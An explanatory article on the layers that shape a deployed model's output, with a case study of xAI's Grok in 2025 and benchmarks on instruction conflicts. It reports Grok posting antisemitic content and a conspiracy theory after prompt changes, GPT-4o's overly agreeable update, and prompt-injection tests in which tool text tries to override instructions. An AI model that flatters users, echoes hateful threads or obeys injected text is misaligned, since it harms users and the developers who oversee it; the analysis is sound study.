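# What AI developers control in a deployed system, and what actually determines its outputs

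## What lies between a developer's instructions and a system's output

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies turn it into a product, such as a support chatbot or a coding assistant, by adding instructions, data sources, filters and ordinary software. Usually at least two parties are involved. A vendor, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model and runs it on computers it owns or rents. A developer, the team that builds the product, sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API) and shows the answers to users.

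Developers write a prompt, choose some tools and set a few parameters. These are a small part of the configuration, which is everything that can affect an output when a request comes in. The configuration also includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the vendor's own prompts and filters, documents that software fetched a moment earlier, and the machines that do the computing. When the product gives a strange answer, developers tend to check the parts they set first, and often they are right to, but other parts can also be the cause. A layer is any part of the configuration that someone can change separately.

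### One support request, layer by layer

A hypothetical shop sells kitchen appliances and accepts returns for 30 days, or 60 if the item broke in transit. The developer of its AI assistant has instructed it in a prompt to be brief and follow the returns policy, and has given it a tool for looking up orders. A customer types, "My kettle came with a cracked lid. Can I still send it back?"

The customer's message first reaches the developer's software, the harness, which assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will receive for this request. The harness puts the developer's system prompt at the front because it contains standing instructions for every customer. It then adds the tool definition (a name, a description and a format for the arguments) and the conversation so far. If the conversation has grown too long, the harness has to shorten it by some rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec*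 (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, says that ChatGPT favours the newest and most relevant messages, and that users may not know which parts the model still receives.

Then the harness searches the shop's help pages and adds the best matches to the prompt. The developer chose the search method, but the returns department wrote the pages, and one of them still gives the return limit as 14 days.

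The harness sends all this to an endpoint, which is an address together with a model name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the name as a route to a service that the vendor assembles at request time, rather than as a label for one fixed model, and the service can differ by user, region, account tier or rollout stage. Some developers also send their traffic through a router, a company that passes requests on to many vendors, which adds another layer that the developers do not run.

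The vendor may add more text to the context. OpenAI reserves the right to insert system messages and acknowledges that developers may not know what they contain or even that they exist. Anthropic's API adds a special system prompt whenever a request includes tools. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists this prompt at 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 under the default settings, and the developer pays for those tokens. The vendor may also run classifiers, which are separate models that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. They should allow a question about a cracked kettle but might block one about mixing descaling acids.

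Few developers look at the next step, in which a chat template joins the separate messages into one continuous text. The template adds markers to show where each message starts and whether it came from the vendor, the developer, the user or a tool. The model receives only that text. The shop's instructions are therefore separated from the customer's complaint by a marker and whatever the model learned in training to do with markers.

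The serving stack, meaning the software and hardware that route the request and compute the answer, cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. That is sampling. The drawn token joins the text and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Temperature is a number that makes the draw more or less adventurous. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, then

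p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a reply can open with only two words, "Yes" with a score of 2 and "Unfortunately" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the reply opens with "Yes" 73 percent of the time. This rises to 88 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62 percent at a temperature of 2.

Many current models also produce reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning effort setting influences how much. Anthropic's *Effort* describes this setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At lower effort, Claude models also make fewer and terser tool calls.

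In the shop's case, the model first returns a tool call, a short structured text asking for the customer's order. The harness runs the lookup, appends the result and sends a second request, so one question from the customer goes through all the steps described so far at least twice. The call's arguments are model output like any other. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a page of its API reference, warns that they may be invalid or contain parameters the developer never defined.

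After the second trip, the model produces an answer. The vendor's classifiers may block it, and the harness may check it for length, format or banned phrases. The customer then reads that she has 60 days, or 14 if the model followed the old help page.

| Layer | Who sets it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The vendor, through training | The vendor; anyone, if it publishes them |
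| Vendor's prompts | The vendor | The vendor, which sometimes publishes them |
| Vendor's filters | The vendor | The vendor; the developer may see only a refusal |
| Developer's system prompt | The developer | The developer and the vendor |
| Tool definitions | The developer or an outside supplier of tools | The developer and the vendor |
| Retrieved documents, tool results | Whoever maintains the data; the developer chooses the search | The developer, if the harness keeps a log |
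| Conversation history | The user and the model; the harness shortens it | The developer; the user sees part |
| Chat template | The vendor, or the host of an open model | The vendor or host; anyone, if the model is open |
| Parameters, such as effort | The developer within limits; otherwise a default applies | The developer sees the value sent, which may differ from the value applied |
| Routing, serving software, hardware | The vendor, host or router | Whoever runs them |
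| Developer's output checks | The developer | The developer |

### The output as a draw

Because of sampling, a configuration does not fix an answer. It fixes a probability for each possible answer, and the customer gets one draw from

P(output | configuration)

where the bar means "given". A single odd reply is weak evidence that anything has changed, and a run of good ones is weaker reassurance than it feels. If the assistant quotes the wrong deadline in 2 percent of conversations, a developer who tries 50 of them will see no error at all about 36 percent of the time (0.98 to the power of 50). Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, helps only somewhat: Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* promises a best effort at repeating the output and no guarantee.

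Now split the configuration into *d*, the part the developer sets, and *u*, everything else. A developer who tests a prompt holds *d* still and averages over whatever *u* happens to be that week:

P(output | d) = Σᵤ P(output | d, u) · P(u)

If the vendor replaces a filter or a colleague edits a help page, P(u) changes, and the left side can change with it although the developer has touched nothing. (The formula treats *u* as independent of *d*, which is a simplification. Anthropic's API adds its tool prompt precisely because the developer defined a tool.)

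To estimate how small *d* is, we can use plausible numbers for the shop. Its input might contain 400 tokens of developer prompt, 300 of tool definitions, 2,500 of help pages, 900 of history, 200 of order data and 25 of complaint, plus Anthropic's 286. The developer wrote 700 of these 4,611 tokens, about 15 percent. This counts only text and leaves out the weights, the filters and the serving software. Length is a poor measure of influence, since a single line of prompt can outweigh pages of retrieved text, but most of what goes into the answer still came from someone other than the developer.

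### What the API leaves to outside developers

Vendors decide which settings developers can change, and some recent models let them change fewer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related sampling parameters, top_p and top_k. Developers also cannot turn off the model's thinking, force it to call a tool, or prefill its answer, which means writing the first words for the model to continue. They still control the prompt, the tool definitions, the effort level and a cap on total output, and most developers can require an answer in a fixed data format.

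Developers also get less information back than the model produces. An article from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, reprinted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, lists what vendors withhold. Anthropic has never returned token probabilities, OpenAI stopped returning them with its GPT-5 models, and Google returns only the top 20. All three provide summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. A developer asking why the assistant said 14 days therefore cannot check whether "60" was almost as probable, or whether the model misread the order date.

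The article calls these restrictions a policy choice, since open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer all of these features. Vendors do have reasons. Full outputs make it easier for a competitor to train an imitation cheaply, and the article cites a study in which prefill attacks worked very well against leading open-weight models. The risk of such attacks seems to justify withholding prefill, at least from unknown customers, but it does little to justify withholding probabilities.

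### Who answers for what

OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out the most explicit division of authority, ranking instructions in a chain of command. Root rules come first, and no message can override them. Next come system rules, which only OpenAI can supply, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and then guidelines that context can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should treat the words "always grant a refund" on a help page as information about the shop, not as an order. The terms can confuse newcomers because many developers call their own instructions the system prompt, while OpenAI now calls them the developer message and reserves "system" for its own.

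The ranking describes the behaviour OpenAI trains its models towards. Unlike file permissions on a computer, which block a forbidden action every time, it does not guarantee that behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. A model may therefore fail to follow a developer's instructions even when the chain of command requires it to.

*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 and found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions can achieve. Some studies report that spelling out values in the prompt reduces unsafe outputs. Others find that models follow values the vendor trained into them, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values added later in a prompt. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control" among policymakers who treat the text of a prompt as a proxy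 for behaviour. They collected claims but ran no tests, and some of the disagreement probably comes from comparing different models in different years. The warning still applies to developers, because a team that has read only the encouraging studies will trust its prompt too much.

Two studies of the AI supply chain trace the difficulty to what each party can see. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in system prompts, describes prompts layered by vendor, deployer and user. Conflicts between these layers are largely invisible to end users, and the prompts themselves are mostly hidden from other deployers. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) adds that a developer who must explain a decision has to build the explanation from whatever upstream suppliers provide, and that it can become less accurate with each step.

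In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh compare such a system to a blended soup, in which nobody can pick out the ingredient that tastes wrong. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed", a database supplies recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the chain ends in a formal report. Each component may have worked as its maker intended. The comparison is a little too pessimistic, because a developer can often remove one component at a time and compare the results, though only for components the developer has access to.

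### Three ways control fails

Sometimes the developer does not know that a layer exists, or knows but cannot read it. If a vendor inserted a message containing an instruction to add safety advice to every answer about electrical goods, the shop's developer could keep rewriting "be brief" without finding out why the answers were still long.

In other cases the developer knows about the layer but misjudges its effect. A team that wants consistent answers might set temperature to zero, but OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the router ignores this parameter for that model. The effort setting can instead have a larger effect than the developer expected. Anthropic warns that its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check when given long agent prompts at low effort. A shop that lowered effort to save money could end up with an assistant that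 no longer looks up orders.

In the remaining failure, someone changes a layer that the developer had understood correctly, and the developer doesn't notice. Ristea and Mavroudis stress that this doesn't require bad faith, since vendors change prompts, filters and serving software during ordinary maintenance. A colleague who edits the returns page can cause the same problem. Even a documented change can go unnoticed. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so a developer who switches from Opus to Fable without ever having set the level gets more thinking than before. The request still succeeds, and according to Anthropic the difference shows up only in cost, speed and results.

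One fault can involve all three. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its standard effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models. Developers who used the setting misjudged what it did, because a hidden step inside the router discarded the value. OpenRouter then fixed the step and posted a notice in its documentation. If a developer missed the notice, a forgotten "low" in their code would have started to take effect that day.

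These failures should be distinguished because they need different remedies. Publishing a prompt reveals a hidden layer of instructions, but not how the model will respond to them. Careful testing before launch can correct a misjudgement, though it does not protect against later edits.

Owning more of the layers helps less than one might expect, because a developer can still misjudge the effects of its own changes. OpenAI is both vendor and developer for ChatGPT, so no outside supplier hides anything about the model from it. Yet in April 2025 it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within four days because training had made the model far too agreeable.

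## Grok in 2025: system prompt lines that overrode the intended behaviour

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also builds a product on its own model. It trains the Grok models and runs @grok, a bot that answers users who tag it in a post on X, Musk's social network. In July 2025 the bot posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler until xAI switched it off. The company then published the prompt lines it held responsible, with a short account of how it had found them.

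### Sixteen hours in July

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". According to xAI's July 2025 statement, the problem began at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, when an update to a code path upstream of the bot triggered deprecated code that added eleven old instructions to its system prompt. Most look harmless, such as the instructions to reply in the language of the post and leave out links. Others told Grok that it was "maximally based" (slang for blunt and unbothered by disapproval) and that it should not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

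By the next morning, xAI's staff had noticed the bad replies, including one in which the bot called itself "MechaHitler". They disabled @grok on X at about 3:13 PM on July 8, roughly 16 hours after the update. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI published an apology and a technical account late that Friday.

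To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which means removing or changing one element at a time and measuring the effect. It traced the fault to three of the eleven lines. In the first, xAI told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In the second, it told Grok to understand the tone, context and language of the post and to "reflect that in your response". The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI deleted all eleven lines, then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies to check that the fault was gone.

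### How other people's posts came to act as instructions

When someone tags @grok, the model receives the thread along with the system prompt. The posts in the thread are material to answer, and under a ranking like OpenAI's chain of command they would have no authority. The line about tone gave them some by telling the model to match the style of the thread, which let whoever had posted there set the style of the reply. The same line that amounted to "write like a baseball fan" in a thread about baseball came close to "write Nazi jokes" in a thread full of them, although nobody at xAI had written that instruction. A developer who tested the line on friendly threads would have seen nothing wrong with it.

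The effect could also compound, because Grok's replies became part of the thread and so part of the context it received when the next user tagged it. xAI reported that the lines made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already triggered, including hate speech, and in some cases ignore its "core values" to keep a reply engaging.

Tone matching probably doesn't explain everything, because some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, according to Engadget. The line about offending people may account for those, but xAI didn't say how much each line contributed.

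On this account, the model was following its developer's instructions, unlike in a jailbreak, where a user's message defeats the developer's rules. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a test of conflicting instructions, distinguishes content that a model receives for a task from authority that a higher-ranking instruction has delegated. xAI's system prompt line delegated authority over tone to anyone with an X account.

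### The May incident and the published prompts

Two months earlier, @grok had failed in a simpler way. Somebody changed its prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) cites questions about a baseball player's performance and a picture of a dog. When users complained, Grok apologised and went straight back to the subject.

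xAI called the change unauthorised. It said that whoever made it had got around the review process, and did not name the person. It had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee for prompt lines that kept Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as sources of misinformation. This time xAI promised stricter review of prompt changes, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

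In July the harmful lines came in through code, which a review of prompt edits could easily miss. In their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked xAI which of the checks promised in May it had put in place, and whether tests before the July 4 release had shown any warning signs.

Publishing the prompt did give outsiders better evidence of its contents than Grok's own statements. In May, Grok told users that its prompt required it to treat "white genocide" as real, but a model can make up answers about its instructions, as it can about anything else. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) uses the public record to trace xAI's edits over one week in July. On July 9, xAI deleted a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. On July 12, it added a similar line.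 On July 15, it removed a passage that included "You never parrot the crap from context", which seems to respond directly to the previous week's fault.

The published record of Grok's prompts was incomplete, however. The programmer Simon Willison (in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*) found that the blamed line about political correctness appears nowhere in its history. Some of the other old lines had been public. In May, The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* quoted "You are extremely skeptical", which was also in the set appended in July. But on July 8, the prompt in the repository differed from the one the model was receiving. Willison called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

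Even a complete record of Grok's system prompts would cover only one of the things that determine its outputs. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer criticised Musk and Trump as it once had, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. Training or a filter could have caused the difference, and neither would appear in the prompts on GitHub.

Companies like to govern behaviour through system prompts because a text edit takes effect at once, unlike retraining. OpenAI used a prompt edit as an emergency measure against GPT-4o's flattery, and a single line was enough to affect Anthropic's Claude Code in 2026. Yet Neumann and her co-authors point out that vendors rarely report systematic tests of what their prompts do. The 109 people they surveyed overwhelmingly wanted to know what system prompts contain. Publishing prompts also lets researchers do some of the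 missing testing. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of odd habits that models pick up in training, repeated its tests on Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts in place. The prompts greatly reduced the odd behaviour but did not eliminate it.

### Whether the fault was independent of the model

xAI's statement called the cause of the July incident "independent of the underlying language model". In a narrow sense this seems right. xAI traced the change to code, with no sign that anyone had altered the weights that night, and it reported that no other service running on Grok models was affected. The ablations also support the claim that the lines mattered. With the same model and the same kind of thread, the bad replies appeared when the lines were present and went away when xAI took them out.

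That comparison varies the prompt and holds the model still. If *L* stands for the three lines, *T* for the threads and *W* for Grok's weights, xAI compared

P(extremist reply | L, T, W) with P(extremist reply | no L, T, W)

To show that the fault was independent of the underlying model, xAI would have had to test a different model with the same system prompt lines and the same thread. If that model had copied the jokey tone of a Nazi thread but left out the Nazism, Grok's training would be part of the cause too. xAI reported no such test. It also gave no rates or sample sizes, and didn't say whether one of the lines was enough by itself to cause the fault.

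Editing the prompt cured the fault, but this doesn't prove that the prompt caused it, because prompt edits can also suppress faults that come from elsewhere. xAI provided an example within days. Its new model, Grok 4, tended to look up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, and xAI adjusted the prompt as a patch while saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

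The Daily Dot reported that users had found strange Grok replies going back to July 5, two days before the update. If those replies had the same cause as the later ones, the update cannot be the whole explanation. The line that xAI deleted from its published prompt on July 9 is an obvious possible cause, since it also encouraged politically incorrect claims, but nobody outside the company can check whether it was.

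The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and traces the incident to Musk's wish to build his politics into the model. It points out that Musk had talked about training Grok on "politically incorrect facts" and that xAI publishes almost nothing about its training. These points are a reason for suspicion more than evidence about the July model. The system prompt lines very likely triggered the posts, but it is still unknown how much Grok's training contributed.

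### Whether models follow the system prompt in a conflict

Experiments from the same year found system prompts to be weak when they conflicted with what users asked for. The three lines in Grok's prompt had much more effect because they encouraged the same behaviour that users were trying to provoke.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 by putting one formatting rule in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. It combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs, tried each pair in both directions, and used software to check the answers. When the models received only one of the rules, they followed it 74.8 to 90.8 percent of the time. When the rules conflicted, the average share of answers that obeyed the system prompt ranged from 9.6 percent for a small Qwen model to 45.8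 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" raised GPT-4o's share on short prompts, but only from 47.0 to 63.8 percent. The models' own tendencies also affected the results, as all six favoured lowercase over capitals whether the system prompt or the user asked for capitals.

A helpful assistant might reasonably give way to a user who wants a short answer, since that user isn't attacking anything. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic material, including 14 prompts based on real custom assistants. One of these assistants writes sales emails and must refuse other work. Asked to write to Apple's chief executive for help cancelling a subscription, GPT-4o declined and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. Another test, which involved no conflict, added between 1 and 20 if-then rules to the prompt of an adventure game.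 The pass rate of every model tested fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. The real prompts collected for the paper contained about five such rules on average.

Results from 2026 are much better for the leading vendors. McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer ran 32 model configurations through 2,688 scenarios, five times each. In some scenarios, the system prompt conflicts with the user's instructions. In others, the user makes an ordinary request and the conflicting instruction is hidden in something a tool returns, such as an email or a web page. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction. Its last two columns separate tool cases where the system prompt had no warning about untrusted tool text from those where it had a detailed one.

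| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool text, all cases | No warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, medium effort | 98.3 | 97.2 | 93.7 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning | 92.7 | 61.2 | 31.0 | 88.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
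| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 | 63.4 | 76.2 |

Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite have almost the same score. The detailed warning nearly triples Grok's score but barely changes Nova's. This is a good reason to suspect that the effect of a prompt line depends on the model that receives it.

The category closest to the July incident is tool text that tries to change the form of the answer, such as its language or capitalisation. Models resisted such text only 49.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 80.3 percent for text that tried to make them disclose information, so form seems easier for outside text to influence than disclosure.

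These scores don't measure the same thing as the 2025 ones, so the gap between 45.8 and 98.3 percent overstates the progress. Open-weight models also still vary widely in how reliably they follow the system prompt. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules. The models followed the system prompt in 10 to 96 percent of conflicts. Compared with a control that put both rules in the user's message, using the system prompt raised compliance with its rule by 45 percentage points for Google's Gemma-4-31B but lowered it by 29 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer using the Llama model would have done better to put the rule in the user's message.

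A system prompt outranks a user's message, but it also comes first and often carries a label such as "operator policy". Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied rank, position and label separately across 14 open-weight models and almost 1.9 million replies. In a typical scenario, up to five sources each ask for a different way of capitalising the field names in a data file. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that obeyed either one. When they were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23 and 63 percent. On tasks with tools and files, every model followed a policy at the start of the conversation less often when it was a real system message than when the same text was in a labelled user message, with thinking on or off. At most 2.9 percent of replies mentioned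 the conflict or hedged, so a developer reading the logs would hardly ever see a sign of one.

Agents complicate this by adding more sources of instructions, such as memory notes, configuration files and other agents. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a few fixed ranks cannot cover all these sources, and proposes letting developers assign each instruction a priority when the request is made. Its benchmark has 853 tasks and up to 12 priority levels. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), a later paper on conflicts between sources, still describes the problem as unsolved.

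### How vendors train models to rank instructions

Models learn to rank instructions in training, so better training examples help a good deal. Mu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on realistic system prompts and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting model beat GPT-4o-mini on all their system prompt benchmarks, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini specifically to rank instructions.

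OpenAI described a newer method in 2026. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a way of narrowing down the acceptable answers. Start with *B*₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the ranks from system to developer to user to tool. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

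If a developer requires English and the user asks for a bulleted list, the model can satisfy both by writing the list in English. If the user asks for French, the two instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the user's request.

Each training task has a simple high-ranking rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether an answer obeys it. A second model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the model in training break the rule, tries it on that model, and revises it based on the result. The model in training then answers the final version several times, and the training rewards the answers that pass the check. Some tasks only look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. Without those tasks, the model became safer but much less helpful.

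GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent after the training. On the two test sets by Mu and colleagues, it rose from 88 to 95 percent and from 82 to 89 percent. Human attackers, working for a bounty and free to refine their attempts, succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks before the training and 11.7 percent after it. But the score stayed at 86 percent when system and developer messages conflicted, as when a vendor's rules conflict with an outside developer's. Ordinary chat got slightly worse, with the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, falling from 71 to 66 percent.

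Training of this kind would probably have done little for @grok in July 2025. Under the system prompt, Grok was supposed to match the thread's tone, so the thread contained no conflicting lower-ranking instruction to reject. The appended lines conflicted with the values that xAI wanted Grok to keep, and the formula doesn't cover conflicts between instructions of equal rank. OpenAI's rule for that case, which appears in a prompt that Guo and colleagues wrote for a monitoring model, is that the later instruction takes precedence. But Laddha and colleagues found that when two lines in the system message conflicted, models, including OpenAI's own open-weight ones, followed the second only 11 to 36 percent of the time. A model may therefore keep following an old line after a developer adds a correction at the end of a long prompt.

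## What happens to requirements that a prompt leaves unsaid

xAI could trace Grok's bad replies to lines that were in the prompt. Developers also depend on behaviour they never asked for, and searching the prompt won't reveal it. A travel assistant may remind customers to check visa rules although nobody told it to, because the model picked up the habit in training. The next model may not have that habit.

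In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how common and stable such habits are. They call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements and so leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible.

### Sixty requirements, stated and unstated

The experiment covered three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, the researchers collected 20 requirements that a developer might have. About a third came from existing prompts. GPT-4o proposed the others, either by brainstorming possible failures or by looking for faults in the outputs of smaller models. Three people per task then marked the proposals they found important, and the researchers kept those that at least one person had marked.

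Each test prompt stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, rotated so that each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Scripts and a grading model then checked the outputs against all 20. The grading model agreed with a human reviewer 95.6 percent of the time.

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt reduced compliance with it by 22.6 percentage points on average. But in 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. They did best on format requirements (70.7 percent of cases) and worst on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather (22.9 percent).

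The 41.1 percent figure depends heavily on how the researchers chose the requirements. The rate was 65.2 percent for requirements from existing prompts and 21.5 percent for those that GPT-4o derived from faulty outputs. The second group was the largest, and its low rate is expected because the researchers found those requirements by looking for failures. The higher rate suggests that developers write down many things that models would do anyway.

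Compliance with unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much as compliance with stated ones across prompts that differed only in which other requirements they included. To test model updates, the researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most updates changed little or helped, but compliance fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim, a change that a developer who had never asked for skimmable text would have had no reason to test for.

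These models are old now, and 60 requirements is a small sample. But the researchers found the same pattern in two more tasks (health advice and lesson planning) and with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How a default passes for an instruction

One of the existing prompts in the study is for a trip adviser. The adviser should give friendly, personalised advice that takes account of budget and dates, and it must not make bookings, but the prompt contains nothing about visas.

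Suppose a developer runs this prompt on model A, which adds a visa reminder to 97 percent of its answers about foreign trips. If the developer reads ten such answers, the chance that all ten contain the reminder is 74 percent. The reminder looks like a result of asking for personalised advice. The developer then switches to model B, which learned to give shorter answers and includes the reminder only 55 percent of the time. Model B's answers are still friendly and it still refuses to make bookings, so in a quick check, the prompt seems to work as before.

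The developer could have added the line "Mention visa requirements for foreign trips". With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Answers with a visa reminder | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 97% | 55% |
| With the line | 99% | 98% |
| Effect of the line | 2 points | 43 points |

A developer who tested model A with and without the line would find it nearly useless and might delete it to shorten the prompt, even though the same line prevents almost all of the failures on model B.

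Reading a few outputs is an unreliable way to notice the loss. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of outputs a developer must read to discover a missing requirement with probability *p*:

N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − a·b·c)

Here *a* is the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, *b* is the share of those inputs on which the model violates it, and *c* is the chance that the developer notices a violation. If a fifth of customers ask about foreign trips and model B omits the reminder in 45 percent of those answers, a developer who never misses an omission needs to read 32 answers for a 95 percent chance of noticing at least one. A developer who notices half of the omissions needs to read 66.

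### Stating everything

Putting every requirement in the prompt is only a partial remedy, because models follow requirements less reliably when there are many. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, models met them 98.7 percent of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, average compliance fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

Some requirements are hard to satisfy together, such as an explanation that beginners can follow and a full account of the error handling. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, consider this kind of conflict an important cause of the decline. It can't be the only one, because Yang and colleagues also found large drops without any obvious conflict.

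Newer models have the same difficulty when given more rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid, and checked every rule with software. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed all of them.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
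| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

This measure is strict, since one missing word in 80 makes an essay fail. The pass rate would fall as rules were added even if the model followed each one as reliably as before. If it follows each rule independently with probability *q*, it follows all *N* with probability *q* to the power of *N*. Sonnet 5's result at 10 rules corresponds to a *q* of about 99.4 percent, which would give 77 percent at 40 rules and 60 percent at 80. The measured results are far lower, so either the model became less reliable on each rule or the rules interfered with each other. The added rules were easier than the first five, which makes the gap more striking.

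The share of individual instructions followed is a more lenient measure. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) rescored a 2025 experiment in which 24 model configurations had to include given keywords in a text. The configurations followed 92 to 100 percent of the instructions when given 10, but only 7 to 69 percent when given 500.

Few products need 500 rules. The agent instructions collected for *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a distinct drop in compliance above 15 constraints for nearly all the models it tested, so adding a few constraints to an ordinary agent prompt can reduce compliance. Compliance can drop sooner when the rules are difficult. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Claude 3.5 kept to a line-length limit in code 97 percent of the time when that was the only rule, but 2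 percent of the time when there were five others.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of this research, reports that repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often brings compliance back to between 90 and 100 percent. Developers can also state only the requirements that the model doesn't already meet. Yang and colleagues built a procedure that searches for the subset of requirements with the best overall compliance. It raised Llama's average by 3.8 percent and shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent. But the best subset depends on the particular model's defaults, so Yang and colleagues recommend continuing to test every requirement, including those left out of the prompt.

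### Instruction files for coding agents

More than 60,000 public repositories contain a file of standing instructions for coding agents, named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They ran four agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such a file, and on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark whose repositories had none. The agents worked without a file, with an agent-generated file and, where the developers had written one, with theirs. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

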